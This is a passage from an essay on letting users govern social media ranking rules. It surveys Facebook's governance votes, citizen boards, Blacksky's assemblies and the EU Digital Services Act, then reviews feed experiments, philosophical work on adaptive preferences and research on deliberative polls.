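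By then the company was having doubts. Schrage (2012), a Facebook vice president, promised a review of the process in *The Facebook Site Governance Vote*. He pointed out that the company now answered to regulators, including the US Federal Trade Commission and the Irish data protection commissioner. In November, Schrage (2012), in *Proposed Updates to our Governing Documents*, proposed to end voting because the 7,000-comment rule "incentivized the quantity of comments over their quality". Users voted on that proposal in a package with other changes, such as new filters for messages, so anyone who liked the filters had to vote against them to keep the right to vote. The day after voting closed, Schrage (2012), in *Our Site Governance Vote*, announced that Facebook was adopting the package.

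The point about regulators is partly right, because a regulator can punish a company and the 589,141 dissatisfied voters could not. But regulators enforce the law, and no law specifies how much a comment should count in a feed's ranking.

### What a turnout threshold does

Part of the problem was that voters had to find the right page, read the proposals and use a special app, all within a week. Schrage says that Facebook told people about the last vote by email and in their feeds, but Engelmann and colleagues found users complaining that the notices had gone to spam folders or had arrived after voting closed. They add that Facebook knew how to get people to vote. An experiment on 61 million of its users during the 2010 US congressional elections had shown that its messages could raise turnout, especially when people saw that their friends had voted, but the company didn't use that method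 for its own votes.

Better publicity would hardly have been enough, since Facebook's third vote, on its data policy, needed about 475 times as many people as took part. The required number was more than twice the 129 million who had voted in the US presidential election a month earlier.

A threshold set as a share of users also rises as the platform grows. Facebook's membership grew about fivefold between the first vote and the last, and the number of votes needed to make a result binding grew with it, while the number of comments needed to call a vote stayed at 7,000. Growth therefore made votes easier to call but harder to make binding, as eWeek's *Facebook to End User Voting on Privacy Policies* observed.

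When a vote needs a minimum turnout to be binding, the side that expects to lose may do better by not voting. Suppose a platform has 100 million users, the threshold is 30 per cent, and 29 million users vote against a change. If nobody else votes, the company may ignore the result. If 2 million supporters of the change also vote, turnout reaches 31 per cent and the change fails. A company that wants the change therefore has a reason to publicise the vote poorly.

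Votes still need some protection against capture by a small group. Without a turnout threshold, about 335,000 people could have settled the rules for a billion in December 2012, and an organised campaign might recruit that many. A lower threshold would not have saved Facebook's system, because turnout in all three votes was below even 1 per cent. Random selection might work better. A survey of 1,000 randomly chosen users will usually come within about three percentage points of the result for all users, provided that most of those invited reply. People who choose to vote in an open ballot may differ from other users, however many of them vote. A company could put a question on the agenda once it received 7,000 comments, then let a randomly chosen panel answer it.

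The panel would also need better information than Facebook's voters had. Many of the comments Engelmann and colleagues analysed were copied declarations forbidding Facebook to use the commenter's data, and these declarations often had little to do with the proposals. The researchers blame this partly on Facebook's control over how it presented each proposal, and recommend that several outside groups offer competing explanations.

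### Fifty-one citizens inside the company

Aytac bases the case for citizen control on the power that ranking gives a few companies, and proposes a permanent Citizen Board of Governance inside every major platform. Each board would have 51 paid members, chosen by lottery for three-year terms, with a third replaced each year. By law, the board could inspect the company's decisions about algorithms, freeze an algorithm already in use, veto a new one or order a replacement. It would have to justify its own decisions at public hearings.

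The members would set goals, and for each project they would choose a university, a research institute or one of the company's own teams to write the code. The company would have to cooperate. Unlike at the Dutch broadcaster NPO, a named team would be responsible for turning the value into code, and the board would supervise that team.

Board members may lack the competence to judge technical questions. When experts disagree, for instance about whether a recommender favours creators from certain groups, Aytac would have them question one another in front of the board so that members could see whose reasoning held up. But a confident expert can win a debate and still be wrong, so the board would also have to check the results later. Each term would begin with a similar hearing about what the board should work on, and campaign groups that collected enough signatures could send speakers.

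The number of decisions may be a bigger problem than their difficulty. The Schwartz Reisman Institute reports that Stray described optimisation inside a platform as "a complicated negotiation between multiple teams who monitor different metrics". If a company tested 2,000 changes a year and the board met on 50 days, the board would have to consider 40 changes at each meeting. It would do better to set limits. For example, it might ask to see only changes that raised the share of hostile posts in the average feed by more than 2 per cent, and leave the rest to the company.

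Aytac expects the boards to resist capture, meaning control by the interests they are supposed to check. Lobbyists can't easily rig a lottery, and members cannot seek re-election. Once the lottery is over, though, everyone knows who the members are, and lobbyists need to win over only 26 of them for a majority. Strict rules on gifts and later employment would help. Lobbyists could also influence a board through its ten expert advisers, one appointed by each of the country's ten largest parties. In the United States, where two parties win nearly every seat, parties that very few people vote for would appoint eight of the ten.

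A board of 51 is also a small sample, as Aytac admits. If 55 per cent of the public favoured a change, a board of that size drawn by simple random sampling would have a majority against it nearly a quarter of the time. A larger board would make fewer such errors, but its members would find it harder to work together.

The members' pay would be a minor expense for companies of this size. The companies would care more about losing revenue if a board chose a rule that led people to spend less time in the app. Some corporate lawyers hold that a company exists only to make money for its shareholders. Aytac replies that legal scholars dispute this, and that a state that authorises corporations may require them to serve public purposes. Operating across borders could also be costly, because each board would have authority in one country. A platform active in 100 countries might have to follow the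 decisions of 100 boards, two of which could order opposite weights for the same post.

Lafont's objection to empowering the few applies more strongly to these boards than to advisory panels, because the boards' decisions would bind everyone. Aytac answers that the boards would take power from unaccountable companies, not from elected parliaments.

### Platform councils

A platform council would usually have less power than a citizen board. The Lowy Institute's *Overcoming digital threats to democracy* describes these councils as regular forums of ordinary users and technical experts, modelled on the press councils that many countries have. They would help shape a platform's rules and decide difficult cases about removing posts or banning people. Proposals differ on whether a council should be national or global and whether its decisions should bind the company. Aytac notes that the version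 promoted by Article 19, a free-speech organisation, relies on voluntary compliance and draws many of its members from civil society groups. That makes it easier to set up than a citizen board, but also easier for a company to ignore.

Meta's Oversight Board, set up in 2020, is the nearest existing example. It decides individual appeals and can advise on policy. Its members are all experts, and critics complain that it is slow and that its remit is too narrow, according to the Lowy Institute.

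Deciding individual cases is a poor way to govern a ranking rule. Suppose a platform multiplies the score of every post in a certain dialect by 0.4. A speaker of that dialect appeals, and a council finds that the platform was wrong to demote her post. The company can restore that post at once, but every other post in the dialect will still be demoted unless the council may also rule on the multiplier.

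Governments can give ordinary citizens a permanent advisory body. In 2019 the parliament of Belgium's German-speaking community created a council of 24 citizens, chosen by lot to serve for 18 months. The council can make recommendations without being asked, and parliament has to respond. No law gives any platform's users comparable power.

### Blacksky's People's Assembly

Blacksky began as a custom feed for Black users of Bluesky and now runs its own app, servers and moderation on the same open network. It consults its members through the People's Assembly, an online tool that Coghill (2026) describes in *What Happens When You Have a Choice?* A member opens an assembly by posting a few "seed statements" for others to vote on. If the organiser allows it, voters can also add their own statements to supply a missing option. Participants in Meta's climate pilot could not do this when they voted.

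By September 2026 Blacksky had used assemblies to discuss labels, its community guidelines and AI. Blacksky (2025) reports that 645 members contributed to the guidelines. *Blacksky Isn't Just Another Bluesky* (Rando, 2026) puts the community at more than 3 million people, and 645 is about 0.02 per cent of that. This is lower than the turnout in any of Facebook's votes, but the comparison is rough because the 3 million is a later figure and may include people who only read a feed. An earlier total of two million was reached by adding subscribers to Blacksky's feeds and subscribers to its moderation service, according to an exchange on New Public.

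There is no known published case of an assembly changing how a Blacksky feed orders posts. Under the guidelines, members will discuss major changes through assemblies, but the team doesn't have to follow the result.

A Blacksky post about AI coding tools shows how much influence the team can have. It listed four options: growing with the help of these tools, raising venture capital, adopting a business model such as advertising or selling user data, or ceasing to grow. The team declared a "strong preference" for the first and promised an assembly to "gauge community sentiment", open only to people who used or supported Blacksky. Coghill says assemblies on AI and other subjects showed that the team's views matched the community's, but gives no vote counts. Members may well have agreed with the team because they had just read that the alternatives included selling their data. Still, the team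 stated its reasons openly, so members could dispute them.

Blacksky's members also have some power that Facebook's users lacked. Other feeds can serve the same open network, so leaving is easier, and the team mentions the risk of losing people to rival feeds. Blacksky also runs its own servers, so it can carry out decisions that another company might block. The team says that its "appview", a central part of that infrastructure, let it lift a ban on a user called Link. But only two developers were working on Blacksky more or less full time when the post appeared, so members could wait a long time for a popular proposal to be built.

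Only Black people may post on Blacksky, and their shared purpose probably makes it easier to agree on rules than on a platform for everyone. Blacksky's *Acorn* offers other communities tools for running their own feeds and moderation. A community that adopts them would still have to decide whether its members or a few administrators control the settings.

### Voting on the feed every morning

In October 2026 Cheng and colleagues proposed two more methods, which they have not tested. One is communal feed curation, in which a community designs a feed around its shared values and publishes it with a short mission statement. Outsiders can subscribe to the feed. The researchers doubt that likes and similar reactions would steer such a feed well enough, and suggest that the community also give it written instructions.

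The other method, the daily algorithm ballot, turns votes into ranking rules most directly. People opening the app in the morning would see one question, such as whether to favour local news or viral posts. The platform would combine the answers within each time zone and adjust everyone's feed for the next 24 hours, while still using each person's follows and interests. In Cheng and colleagues' example, a banner announces 30 per cent more local news, 15 per cent more views from across the political divide and 20 per cent less weight for viral posts.

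These adjustments might change very little. Suppose the platform applied them by multiplying each post's score. With the comment-heavy weights in the first two-post example, the angry post scored 1.05 and the bus-route explainer 0.28. Raising the explainer's score by 30 per cent gives 0.36, and lowering the angry post's by 20 per cent gives 0.84, so the angry post still comes first. Whoever set the ordinary weights and the size of the adjustments would have more power than the voters.

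A daily vote would also favour people who open the app often. If 1,000 people open it every day and 3,000 open it once a week, the daily users are a quarter of the total but could cast about 70 per cent of an average day's votes. Cheng and colleagues would limit voting to verified accounts to prevent manipulation, but that would not correct this imbalance. Counting one vote per person over a whole week would correct it, but the result would then last longer, so a mistake would no longer expire the next morning.

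### What European law asks of platforms

Articles 27 and 38 of the Digital Services Act give individual users explanations and choices. Articles 34 and 35 deal with harm to society. Article 34 requires the largest platforms to assess, at least once a year, the risks their services pose to areas such as fundamental rights, elections and public debate, including risks from their recommender systems. Article 35 requires them to reduce those risks and lists changes to recommender systems among the possible measures.

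The Act mentions affected people mainly in Recital 90, part of its preamble. It says platforms should test their assumptions with the groups most affected by the risks and by the measures against them. Where appropriate, platforms should also involve representatives of users and affected groups, independent experts and civil society organisations, for example through surveys, focus groups or round tables. Courts use recitals to interpret a law, but a recital creates no duty by itself. If a hostility classifier discriminated against dialect speakers, a platform might have to correct it, but the Act would not require the platform to adopt the correction those speakers preferred.

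In *Reclaiming the Algorithm*, Szymielewicz describes practice so far as disappointing. Szymielewicz works for Panoptykon, a Polish digital-rights group that campaigns to change these systems. Civil society groups that examined the platforms' first risk reports found much recycled material about content moderation, little acknowledgement of risks from design, and unsupported claims about what the platforms had done. Such reports can hardly show that affected groups helped change a ranking rule, and no clear case of that has emerged.

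Enforcement has been cautious too. The main test is the European Commission's investigation into TikTok's part in Romania's 2024 presidential election, in which the little-known candidate Călin Georgescu rose suddenly after a very influential campaign on the app. The investigation was still open when Szymielewicz wrote, and outsiders did not know whether TikTok had changed its recommender system. Independent auditors and researchers with access to platform data may eventually find out more, but the auditing and data access schemes are both at an early stage.

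Platforms can act quickly when they choose to. Before the 2020 US election, Facebook made dozens of temporary changes to its feed, some of which demoted posts that were likely to contain hate speech or that alleged voter fraud. Szymielewicz objects that the company made them alone, and that the public still knows little about the changes or their effects. A company can't organise focus groups in the middle of such an emergency, but it could put proposed changes to a standing board of users the same day.

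## If feeds shape people's values, can users' choices be trusted?

A standing board of users could vote on the comment weight every month, but its members would go on reading the company's feed between meetings. If years of angry posts have convinced them that politics is mostly anger, they may see nothing wrong with a rule that puts angry posts first. The company could then cite their votes as proof that people want the feed it gave them. The worry comes down to a short argument:

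1. Users will choose a ranking rule according to their values.
2. The present ranking rule has influenced those values.
3. The influence has made users more favourable to the present rule.
4. Their choice may therefore ratify the present rule without giving any independent reason to think it a good one.

The conclusion depends on the claim that the influence favours the present rule. A feed that made its users miserable would influence them too, but they might vote to get rid of it.

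### From values to votes

How circular the process is depends on how people express their choice. If a company infers what users want from their clicks, the process is almost entirely circular, because people click on what comes first and the clicks then count in favour of the rule that put it there. A ballot gives people a chance to reflect. *Human bias in algorithm design* (2023) gives the example of Netflix users who fill their watch lists with highbrow films but end up streaming the lowbrow ones that the algorithm recommends. The lists show what these users think they should watch, which can differ from what they want at the moment they click.

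People don't vote on values alone, though. Some will choose the present rule because it is familiar or because their income depends on it. Beliefs also affect how people apply their values. The user in Vienna may value civility as much as ever but vote against a hostility classifier because she now thinks her neighbours enjoy hostile arguments. A feed could therefore sway her vote by changing her opinions or her beliefs about other people, even if her values stayed the same.

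### Effects on political attitudes

Most of the experiments concern American politics. Many measure affective polarisation, the gap between how people feel about their own party and how they feel about the other, often using ratings from 0 (cold) to 100 degrees (warm).

Two teams ran trials with Meta around the 2020 election. *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior in an Election Campaign?* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports the newest-first trial discussed earlier. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) reports a trial that moved down posts from friends, pages and groups that shared a person's politics.

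Three other teams worked without the platforms' cooperation. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024; a version appeared in *Science* in 2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues used a browser extension to move hostile political posts up or down in people's feeds. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues paid people to use either X's ranked feed or its newest-first feed. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026), Stray, Baker and colleagues tested five new ranking rules on three platforms at once.

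The table gives some effects in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely people's answers differ. All of these effects are small.

| Experiment | Participants | Length of change | Change to the feed | Effect on political attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | Facebook and Instagram users | 3 months | Newest posts first | No significant change |
| Nyhan and colleagues | 23,377 Facebook users | 3 months | Share of posts from like-minded sources cut from 54% to 36% | No measurable change on eight measures |
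| Piccardi and colleagues | 1,256 X users | 7 days | Fewer or more hostile posts | 2.1 degrees warmer to the other party with fewer, 2.5 colder with more |
| Gauthier and colleagues | 4,965 X users | About 7 weeks | Ranked feed switched on or off | On: policy views 0.12 SD more conservative. Off: no significant change |
| Stray and colleagues | 9,386 users of Facebook, Reddit and X | Up to 6 months | Five new ranking rules | Polarisation 0.027 SD lower, and the gap in warmth 1.5 degrees smaller |

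Two of the rules in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge favoured posts that classifiers rated as compassionate, curious or well reasoned, and one of these also demoted insults and moral outrage. A third replaced political posts with examples of liberals or conservatives taking unexpected positions. A fourth replaced political posts with ones that a language model predicted both Republicans and Democrats would value. The last added news from 95 sources across the political spectrum.

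Only the rule that demoted insults and the rule that added news each had a significant effect on polarisation on its own. The researchers found no change in empathy for the other party, support for partisan violence or knowledge of the news. They could alter feeds only on desktop computers, although most people use social media mainly on their phones. The final survey received just 3,739 responses.

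The results from X may explain why the 2020 experiments found so little. Gauthier and colleagues moved some people who had been using the newest-first feed to the ranked feed. Of these, 25.2 per cent called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6 per cent of those who stayed on the newest-first feed. Moving people the other way had no comparable effect. The ranked feed had led some people to follow conservative activists, and users generally kept following such accounts after leaving it. A trial that switches off a ranking rule may therefore find no change even if the rule influenced people years ago. But the people on X's newest-first feed had chosen it over the default, so they may have reacted differently from most users.

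Facebook's temporary changes to its feed around the 2020 election complicate the comparison, because the control groups did not always have the usual feed. The null results should still be taken seriously. Meta could not suppress findings, according to *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* by CSMaP, a research centre at New York University. Nyhan and colleagues could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more, and they note that explicitly political posts made up only about 7 per cent of what a typical user saw. They suggest that what people see may reflect their identity more than it forms their views, in which case the circularity argument reverses cause and effect.

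Even small effects could decide a close vote. If opinions about a ranking rule followed a bell curve, a shift of 0.12 SD would move at most about 5 people in 100 from one side to the other, and a shift of 0.027 SD would move about 1. The larger shift could turn a 52 per cent majority into a minority, but not a 60 per cent majority. None of these experiments measured opinions about ranking rules, and years of exposure might have larger effects.

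Experiments that change some people's feeds also miss the effect on what everyone else writes. Clementson (2026) argues in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe* that people learn from ranking which messages spread, and that this gradually changes the information available to everyone. In a typical trial, both groups read posts by people who write for the existing ranking rule, so comparing the groups can't detect this change.

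### Beliefs about what others think

Feeds may distort people's sense of others' opinions more readily than they change people's own. Northwestern University's *'Diversifying' social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) describes a Bluesky experiment in which William Brady and colleagues tested this. For eight weeks around the 2024 US election, they randomly gave 2,000 Democrats and Republicans a newest-first feed, an engagement-based feed or a "diversified" feed that reduced the influence of extreme users. The engagement-based feed contained about 37 per cent more moral outrage than the newest-first feed before the election and nearly 80 per cent more after it.

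People with the engagement-based feed overestimated how much others in their network disliked the opposing party, according to Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026). They also thought their network was less tolerant of toxic posts than it was. Brady suggests that they saw many fights around such posts and took them as a sign of disapproval. Northwestern's press release quotes him describing the opposite error, but it also says the direction surprised the researchers, which fits Kellogg's version better. A published summary of the paper, *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election*, says accuracy fell by about five points on the survey's scale. *Engagement-based algorithms disrupt human social norm learning* reports four studies with 7,295 people on a simulated platform, which also suggest that these algorithms distort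 how people perceive social norms.

These two errors could push a vote in opposite directions. A user who overestimates her neighbours' hostility may think that trying for a civil feed is hopeless and vote to keep the current rule. If she also underestimates their tolerance of toxic posts, she may expect wide support for demoting those posts and vote for a change.

A label saying that an algorithm recommended a post seems to matter much less. In *Recommended to you*, Geber and Stahel (2026) asked 1,021 social media users in Switzerland to imagine seeing a post about "digital immortality", the use of technology to interact with dead people. They varied whether the post was labelled as recommended by a friend, by an algorithm, by an algorithm because it was "most read", or not labelled at all. The label made no difference to how common or acceptable people thought it was to discuss the subject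 or act on it. But people who thought their friends and family cared about the subject were more likely to say they would discuss it. One label on one imagined post is a weak test of a feed's influence, since a feed can show someone hundreds of posts a day and leave out other views.

### Do feeds change moral values?

There is much less evidence on moral values themselves. Piccardi and colleagues gave participants a questionnaire on personal values before their experiment but did not repeat it afterwards, so they couldn't tell whether a week of different posts had changed the answers. Gauthier and colleagues found no effect on which party people identified with. The University of St. Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* (2026) suggests that these party identities may take longer to shift than opinions on current issues.

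Party identity is not a moral value either. A feed may change someone's mind about an investigation by changing her view of who is breaking the law, even though she values the rule of law as much as before. To find out whether ranking changes values, researchers could assign new users to different ranking rules and ask them the same questions about truthfulness, fairness and loyalty for several years. Until someone does this, it remains plausible but unproven that the current ranking rule has influenced users' values. The evidence better supports the narrower claim that some feeds influence the opinions and beliefs people use when they apply their values.

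### Would users ratify the present rule?

Users don't always prefer the feed they have. After the election, participants in Brady's study enjoyed Bluesky more with the diversified feed than with the engagement-based one. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content* (Milli et al., 2025) found that Twitter's engagement-based ranking showed people more hostility towards their political opponents than a newest-first feed did, and left them feeling worse about those opponents. Yet users did not prefer the political tweets it selected.

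The Prosocial Ranking Challenge gives more reason to worry. Its new ranking rules made people less polarised, but users rated their experience slightly lower, by 0.038 SD. *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* offers two possible reasons: the team had done little testing with users beforehand, and news about the other side may just be depressing. If those users had voted on how pleasant each feed was, the old feed might have won. That would not prove the old feed had shaped their tastes, because people may dislike depressing news whatever feed they are used to.

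### Preferences that adjust to circumstances

An adaptive preference is one that a person forms by adjusting to her circumstances, so it may be poor evidence of what is good for her. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster discusses the fable of a fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. The fox stops wanting the grapes because he can't have them, but he doesn't notice that this is why. Elster distinguishes this from deliberately learning to be content with what one can have. Similarly, a dialect speaker whose posts never reach anyone might come to believe that she never wanted an audience. Her vote for a rule that demotes dialect would then be weak evidence that the rule did her no harm.

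The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen found a similar problem in surveys of well-being. His *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985) discusses a 1944 survey near Calcutta, the year after the Bengal famine began. Almost half of the widowers complained of poor health, but only about one in forty widows did, although the widows were generally more deprived. In *Women and Human Development* (2000), the philosopher Martha Nussbaum describes malnourished women in Andhra Pradesh who did not protest about their lack of clean water until a government programme made them more aware of it. She concludes that some basic capabilities matter whether or not people ask for them.

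A poor feed is a far smaller deprivation than hunger, and most users can find alternatives to compare it with. The analogy therefore works better for a creator who has lost nearly all her readers than for a user who puts up with too much celebrity gossip.

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen describes another way for values to change in *Value Capture* (2024). A person with rich values that are hard to state enters a setting that offers a simpler version, usually a number, and begins to act on the number instead. Someone may buy a step counter to get healthier and end up caring mainly about steps. On a platform, a writer who wanted to explain the bus routes to her neighbours may begin to write for likes. If she then votes on a ranking rule, she may choose the one that would bring her the most likes. Unlike the fox, she doesn't have to give anything up, and she may be delighted with her results,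 so a satisfaction survey would miss the problem. Nguyen relies on examples and analysis, which doesn't establish how often this happens to users.

### Can reflection correct inherited prejudice?

Careful reflection may not undo such influences. Reflective equilibrium, in which people adjust their judgments and principles until the two are consistent, starts from judgments they already have. The philosopher Richard Brandt objected in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979) that coherence doesn't make a set of beliefs credible unless some of them were already credible for another reason.

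Peter Singer, an Australian philosopher, made a related objection in *Sidgwick and Reflective Equilibrium* (1974). He suggested that many moral judgments come from discarded religions, distorted views of sex, or customs that once helped a group to survive. Making such judgments consistent would not remove the inherited prejudice. A user who has learned from her feed to despise the other party could revise all her principles to fit that feeling, and her prejudice would only become more consistent.

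Singer considered setting particular judgments aside and starting again from principles that seem self-evident. Brandt would have people confront the relevant facts repeatedly and vividly, then keep only the desires that survive. Neither is easy to apply to a ranking rule, because people would still need to decide which principles are self-evident and which facts are relevant.

Daniels's version of reflective equilibrium partly answers this question because it includes background theories, and a user could count research on feeds among them. If she learned that people with engagement-based feeds overestimate partisan hostility, she would have a reason to distrust her own impression of the other party, even if it fitted all her other beliefs.

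### Influence does not always discredit a view

All values have causes, including parents, schools and newspapers. In *If You're an Egalitarian, How Come You're So Rich?* (2000), the philosopher G. A. Cohen recalls that he accepted a distinction between kinds of truth after studying at Oxford, then realised that people who had studied at Harvard mostly rejected it. Cohen found this disturbing, but the cause of a belief doesn't by itself show that the belief is false. A user may care about tenants' rights because her feed showed her a furious post from people without heating. The post influenced her by giving her a relevant fact, which is different from wearing down her resistance through repetition.

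It may matter more whether she would accept the influence if she understood it. The philosopher John Christman proposed such a test in *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991). Roughly, a desire is a person's own if she would not have resisted the process that produced it, had she attended to that process. A platform could tell the user in Vienna that her feed had shown her three angry posts for every calm one because angry posts drew more comments. If she still thought angry posts deserved that much space, others would have less reason to dismiss her vote. If the explanation alarmed her, she could reconsider before voting.

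But the influence would already have affected her judgment, and a thorough enough influence could make her approve of it. Christman therefore requires the reflection itself to be free of distorting factors, which means someone must decide what counts as distortion. The test is better at identifying influences that people reject than at showing that the influences they accept are legitimate.

Outside influences also shape the values of the people who design feeds. Many of them use the same platforms as users, and some work all day to raise retention, so Nguyen's account may fit them at least as well as it fits users. Researchers bring values to their work too. Brady told Kellogg Insight that his team was "not making any claims about what is good or bad", but somebody had to decide what counted as toxic or constructive in the feed Northwestern describes, which made toxic posts less likely to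 appear and constructive dialogue more likely.

If outside influence disqualified people from choosing a ranking rule, it would disqualify the company too. The circularity argument therefore doesn't justify leaving decisions with designers. But users' choices may still be unreliable, and users need a way to find out how much their votes depend on the feeds they have been reading.

### Trying other feeds before deciding

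In *Utilitarianism* (1863), the English philosopher John Stuart Mill held that people who have experienced two pleasures are the best judges of which is better. By the same reasoning, users could spend time with several feeds before choosing a default, so that they would be judging alternatives they had seen.

A company could also use such a trial to test the circularity argument. Suppose that for three months 500 volunteers read a feed ranked by engagement and another 500 read one ranked by whether people say a post was worth their time. If 60 per cent of each group then voted for the second feed, the feed they had read would seem to have made little difference. If 75 per cent of the second group voted for it but only 35 per cent of the first group did, the 40-point gap would be due to what they had read. The overall vote of 55 per cent would then depend heavily on how many people had tried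 each feed.

Trying three feeds one after another would take about nine months, because industry experience that Stray and colleagues cite suggests that users need about three months to adjust to a new ranking rule. Some volunteers would also get a feed that misinformed or upset them. The experiments on X suggest a further problem, since accounts that people began to follow under one rule would carry over to the next. Resetting each person's list of followed accounts between feeds would help, but it could remove accounts the person had come to value.

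Volunteers would still see posts written for the old default. To learn how writers would adapt, a platform would have to change the default for a whole community, including people who had not volunteered. Bluesky may be an easier place to start, since members of the Prosocial Ranking Challenge team are building GreenEarth, an open-source system that will let Bluesky users try and create feeds of this kind.

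### Decisions that expire

Users could also make each decision temporary. For example, they might cut the comment weight from 10 to 2 for a year, after which the change would lapse unless a new panel renewed it. People who suspected that the old feed had biased the first vote could then challenge the result.

Some of the burden of this flexibility would fall on creators. A local journalist might spend months learning to write for the new rule, only to lose her audience when it expired. Engineers would have to keep the old system ready, and a review after a few weeks might mostly measure annoyance at the change. The default after a decision lapses also matters. If the feed always returned to engagement ranking, supporters of any other rule would have to win every review to keep it, and a single loss would restore engagement ranking.

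Even if an old rule were restored, people would keep some of the accounts they had found and the opinions they had formed under the new one. By the review date they might also have grown used to the new feed, just as they had to the old one, so a panel that looked only at satisfaction could repeat the original problem. The panel would learn more if it also checked whether users had become better or worse at estimating what their neighbours think.

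### Keeping some conditions off the ballot

A third approach would prevent ordinary votes from removing the conditions people need for reflective judgment. Users could choose how much a comment counts, but a simple majority could not abolish the right to switch feeds or hide every argument against the current rule. Brown's guaranteed minimum audience would be another such protection. Constitutions protect free speech and fair elections for a similar reason. The American legal scholar John Hart Ely argued in *Democracy and Distrust* (1980) that courts should intervene when those in power block the political process through which others could challenge them.

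Some protections could be measurable limits. A platform might reject any rule that made users' estimates of other people's views more than two points less accurate than a newest-first feed did. If the engagement-based feed caused a loss on this scale like the one of about five points in Brady's study, it would fail. The platform would have to survey users regularly, and someone would have to choose the questions and defend the limit. A feed could also pass while doing badly on something harder to measure, such as whether people exchange reasons.

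The greater harm is to users' authority. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron argues in *Law and Disagreement* (1999) that people disagree about rights as reasonably as they disagree about policy, so putting rights beyond a vote gives the views of a few officials or judges more weight than everyone else's. The six conditions for reflected judgment are open to the same objection. They come from particular philosophers, and someone whose religion values obedience above questioning might reject several of them.

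Users could keep the final say if changing a protected condition required a two-thirds vote, then a second two-thirds vote a year later by people who had spent that year on different feeds. This would make it harder for a majority to vote away the protections that let it change its mind, but it would also keep a badly written protection in force for at least a year after users noticed the mistake.

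## Does taking part improve moral judgment, and for whom?

Protecting the conditions for reflected judgment makes sense only if people judge better under them. Researchers have tested this mainly by inviting people to discuss public policy and comparing their opinions before and after. They have learned a fair amount about the participants but much less about people who don't take part, who would be nearly all the users of a large platform.

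### A weekend in Dallas

In September 2019, 523 registered voters from across the United States spent a long weekend in a Dallas hotel discussing immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy. This was a deliberative poll called America in One Room. In *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021) compared these voters with 844 others who answered essentially the same questionnaires but did not attend.

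Everyone rated 47 proposals from 0 to 10. On 26 of these, many Democrats started at one end of the scale and many Republicans at the other. After the weekend, the parties' average ratings were closer on 22 of the 26. Among Republicans, support for making undocumented immigrants return home before applying to live in the United States fell from 79 to 40 per cent. Among Democrats, support for giving every newborn a government-funded bond fell from 62 to 21 per cent. The control group's opinions hardly changed.

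The parties' views sometimes became closer even though only one party moved toward the other. Most Democrats already opposed sending immigrants home first, and they opposed it more strongly after the weekend. The gap narrowed because Republicans moved much further in the same direction.

Participants also felt warmer toward the other party. On a 100-degree scale, Democrats' rating of Republicans rose by 13 degrees and Republicans' rating of Democrats by 14, compared with about 2 degrees in Piccardi and colleagues' experiment, which showed people fewer hostile posts on X. The Dallas participants with the most extreme opinions generally warmed the most, although this may be partly because they had little room to become colder, as the ten most extreme Republicans had started at an average of 5 degrees.

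Fishkin and his co-authors credit the design, including the balanced briefings, neutral moderators and private questionnaires instead of a show of hands. Discussion also seems to matter, because earlier deliberative polls found little or no change of opinion among people who received only the information.

Many of the changes did not last. Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues surveyed both groups again ten months later (*Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, 2024). Participants' policy views had moved a long way back, and the comparison with the control group no longer showed a clear effect. But participants were following the presidential campaign more closely than the control group and were more likely to think their political opinions worth hearing. More of them also knew which party controlled each house of Congress. This knowledge had not improved by the end of the weekend, so they probably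 gained it afterwards.

Participants' votes in 2020 also matched their policy views more closely than the control group's did, which suggests that they had become better at acting on their own reasons. Shortly before the election, Joe Biden led Donald Trump by 28.2 percentage points among participants but by 3.8 in the control group. This gap is harder to interpret because some of it may reflect who went to Dallas. A statistical model using only what the researchers knew about participants before the weekend predicted most of their voting intentions well. It was wrong mainly about people with moderate policy views.

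### When discussion makes people more extreme

An experiment in Colorado had the opposite result. *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie, 2007) describes how 63 people discussed global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. Residents of Boulder, a mostly liberal city, and Colorado Springs, a mostly conservative one, talked only with people from their own city. Afterwards the liberals were more liberal on all three issues and the conservatives more conservative. *When Deliberation Produces Extremism* (Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie, 2010) adds that members of each group also became more alike, even in the opinions they gave anonymously, so they were not just saying what the others wanted to hear.

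The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, one of the three researchers, explains such results partly by the arguments available to a group. Suppose six users meet to discuss demoting angry posts. Each knows two arguments in favour that nobody else knows, and one of them also knows an argument against. If they share everything, they will all have heard twelve arguments for demotion and one against. People also compare themselves with the rest of the group and move towards the side it seems to favour.

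Sunstein acknowledges that Fishkin's groups do not systematically polarise, and attributes this to their distinctive setting and the materials they receive. *Deliberative Distortions?* (Luskin, Sood and colleagues, 2022) tested for polarisation in 21 deliberative polls by measuring whether each small group's average opinion moved towards the nearer end of the scale. On a scale from 0 to 1, a group that goes from 0.7 to 0.8 has polarised by 0.1, and one that goes from 0.7 to 0.6 has moderated by 0.1. Across 2,601 combinations of group and issue, the study found no routine polarisation and a slight tendency towards moderation.

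They also checked whether groups moved towards the initial opinions of their male, better-educated or richer members, and found a slight tendency in the other direction. That is reassuring, but it doesn't show that everyone had an equal chance to speak, or how the only dialect speaker in a group of ten would fare.

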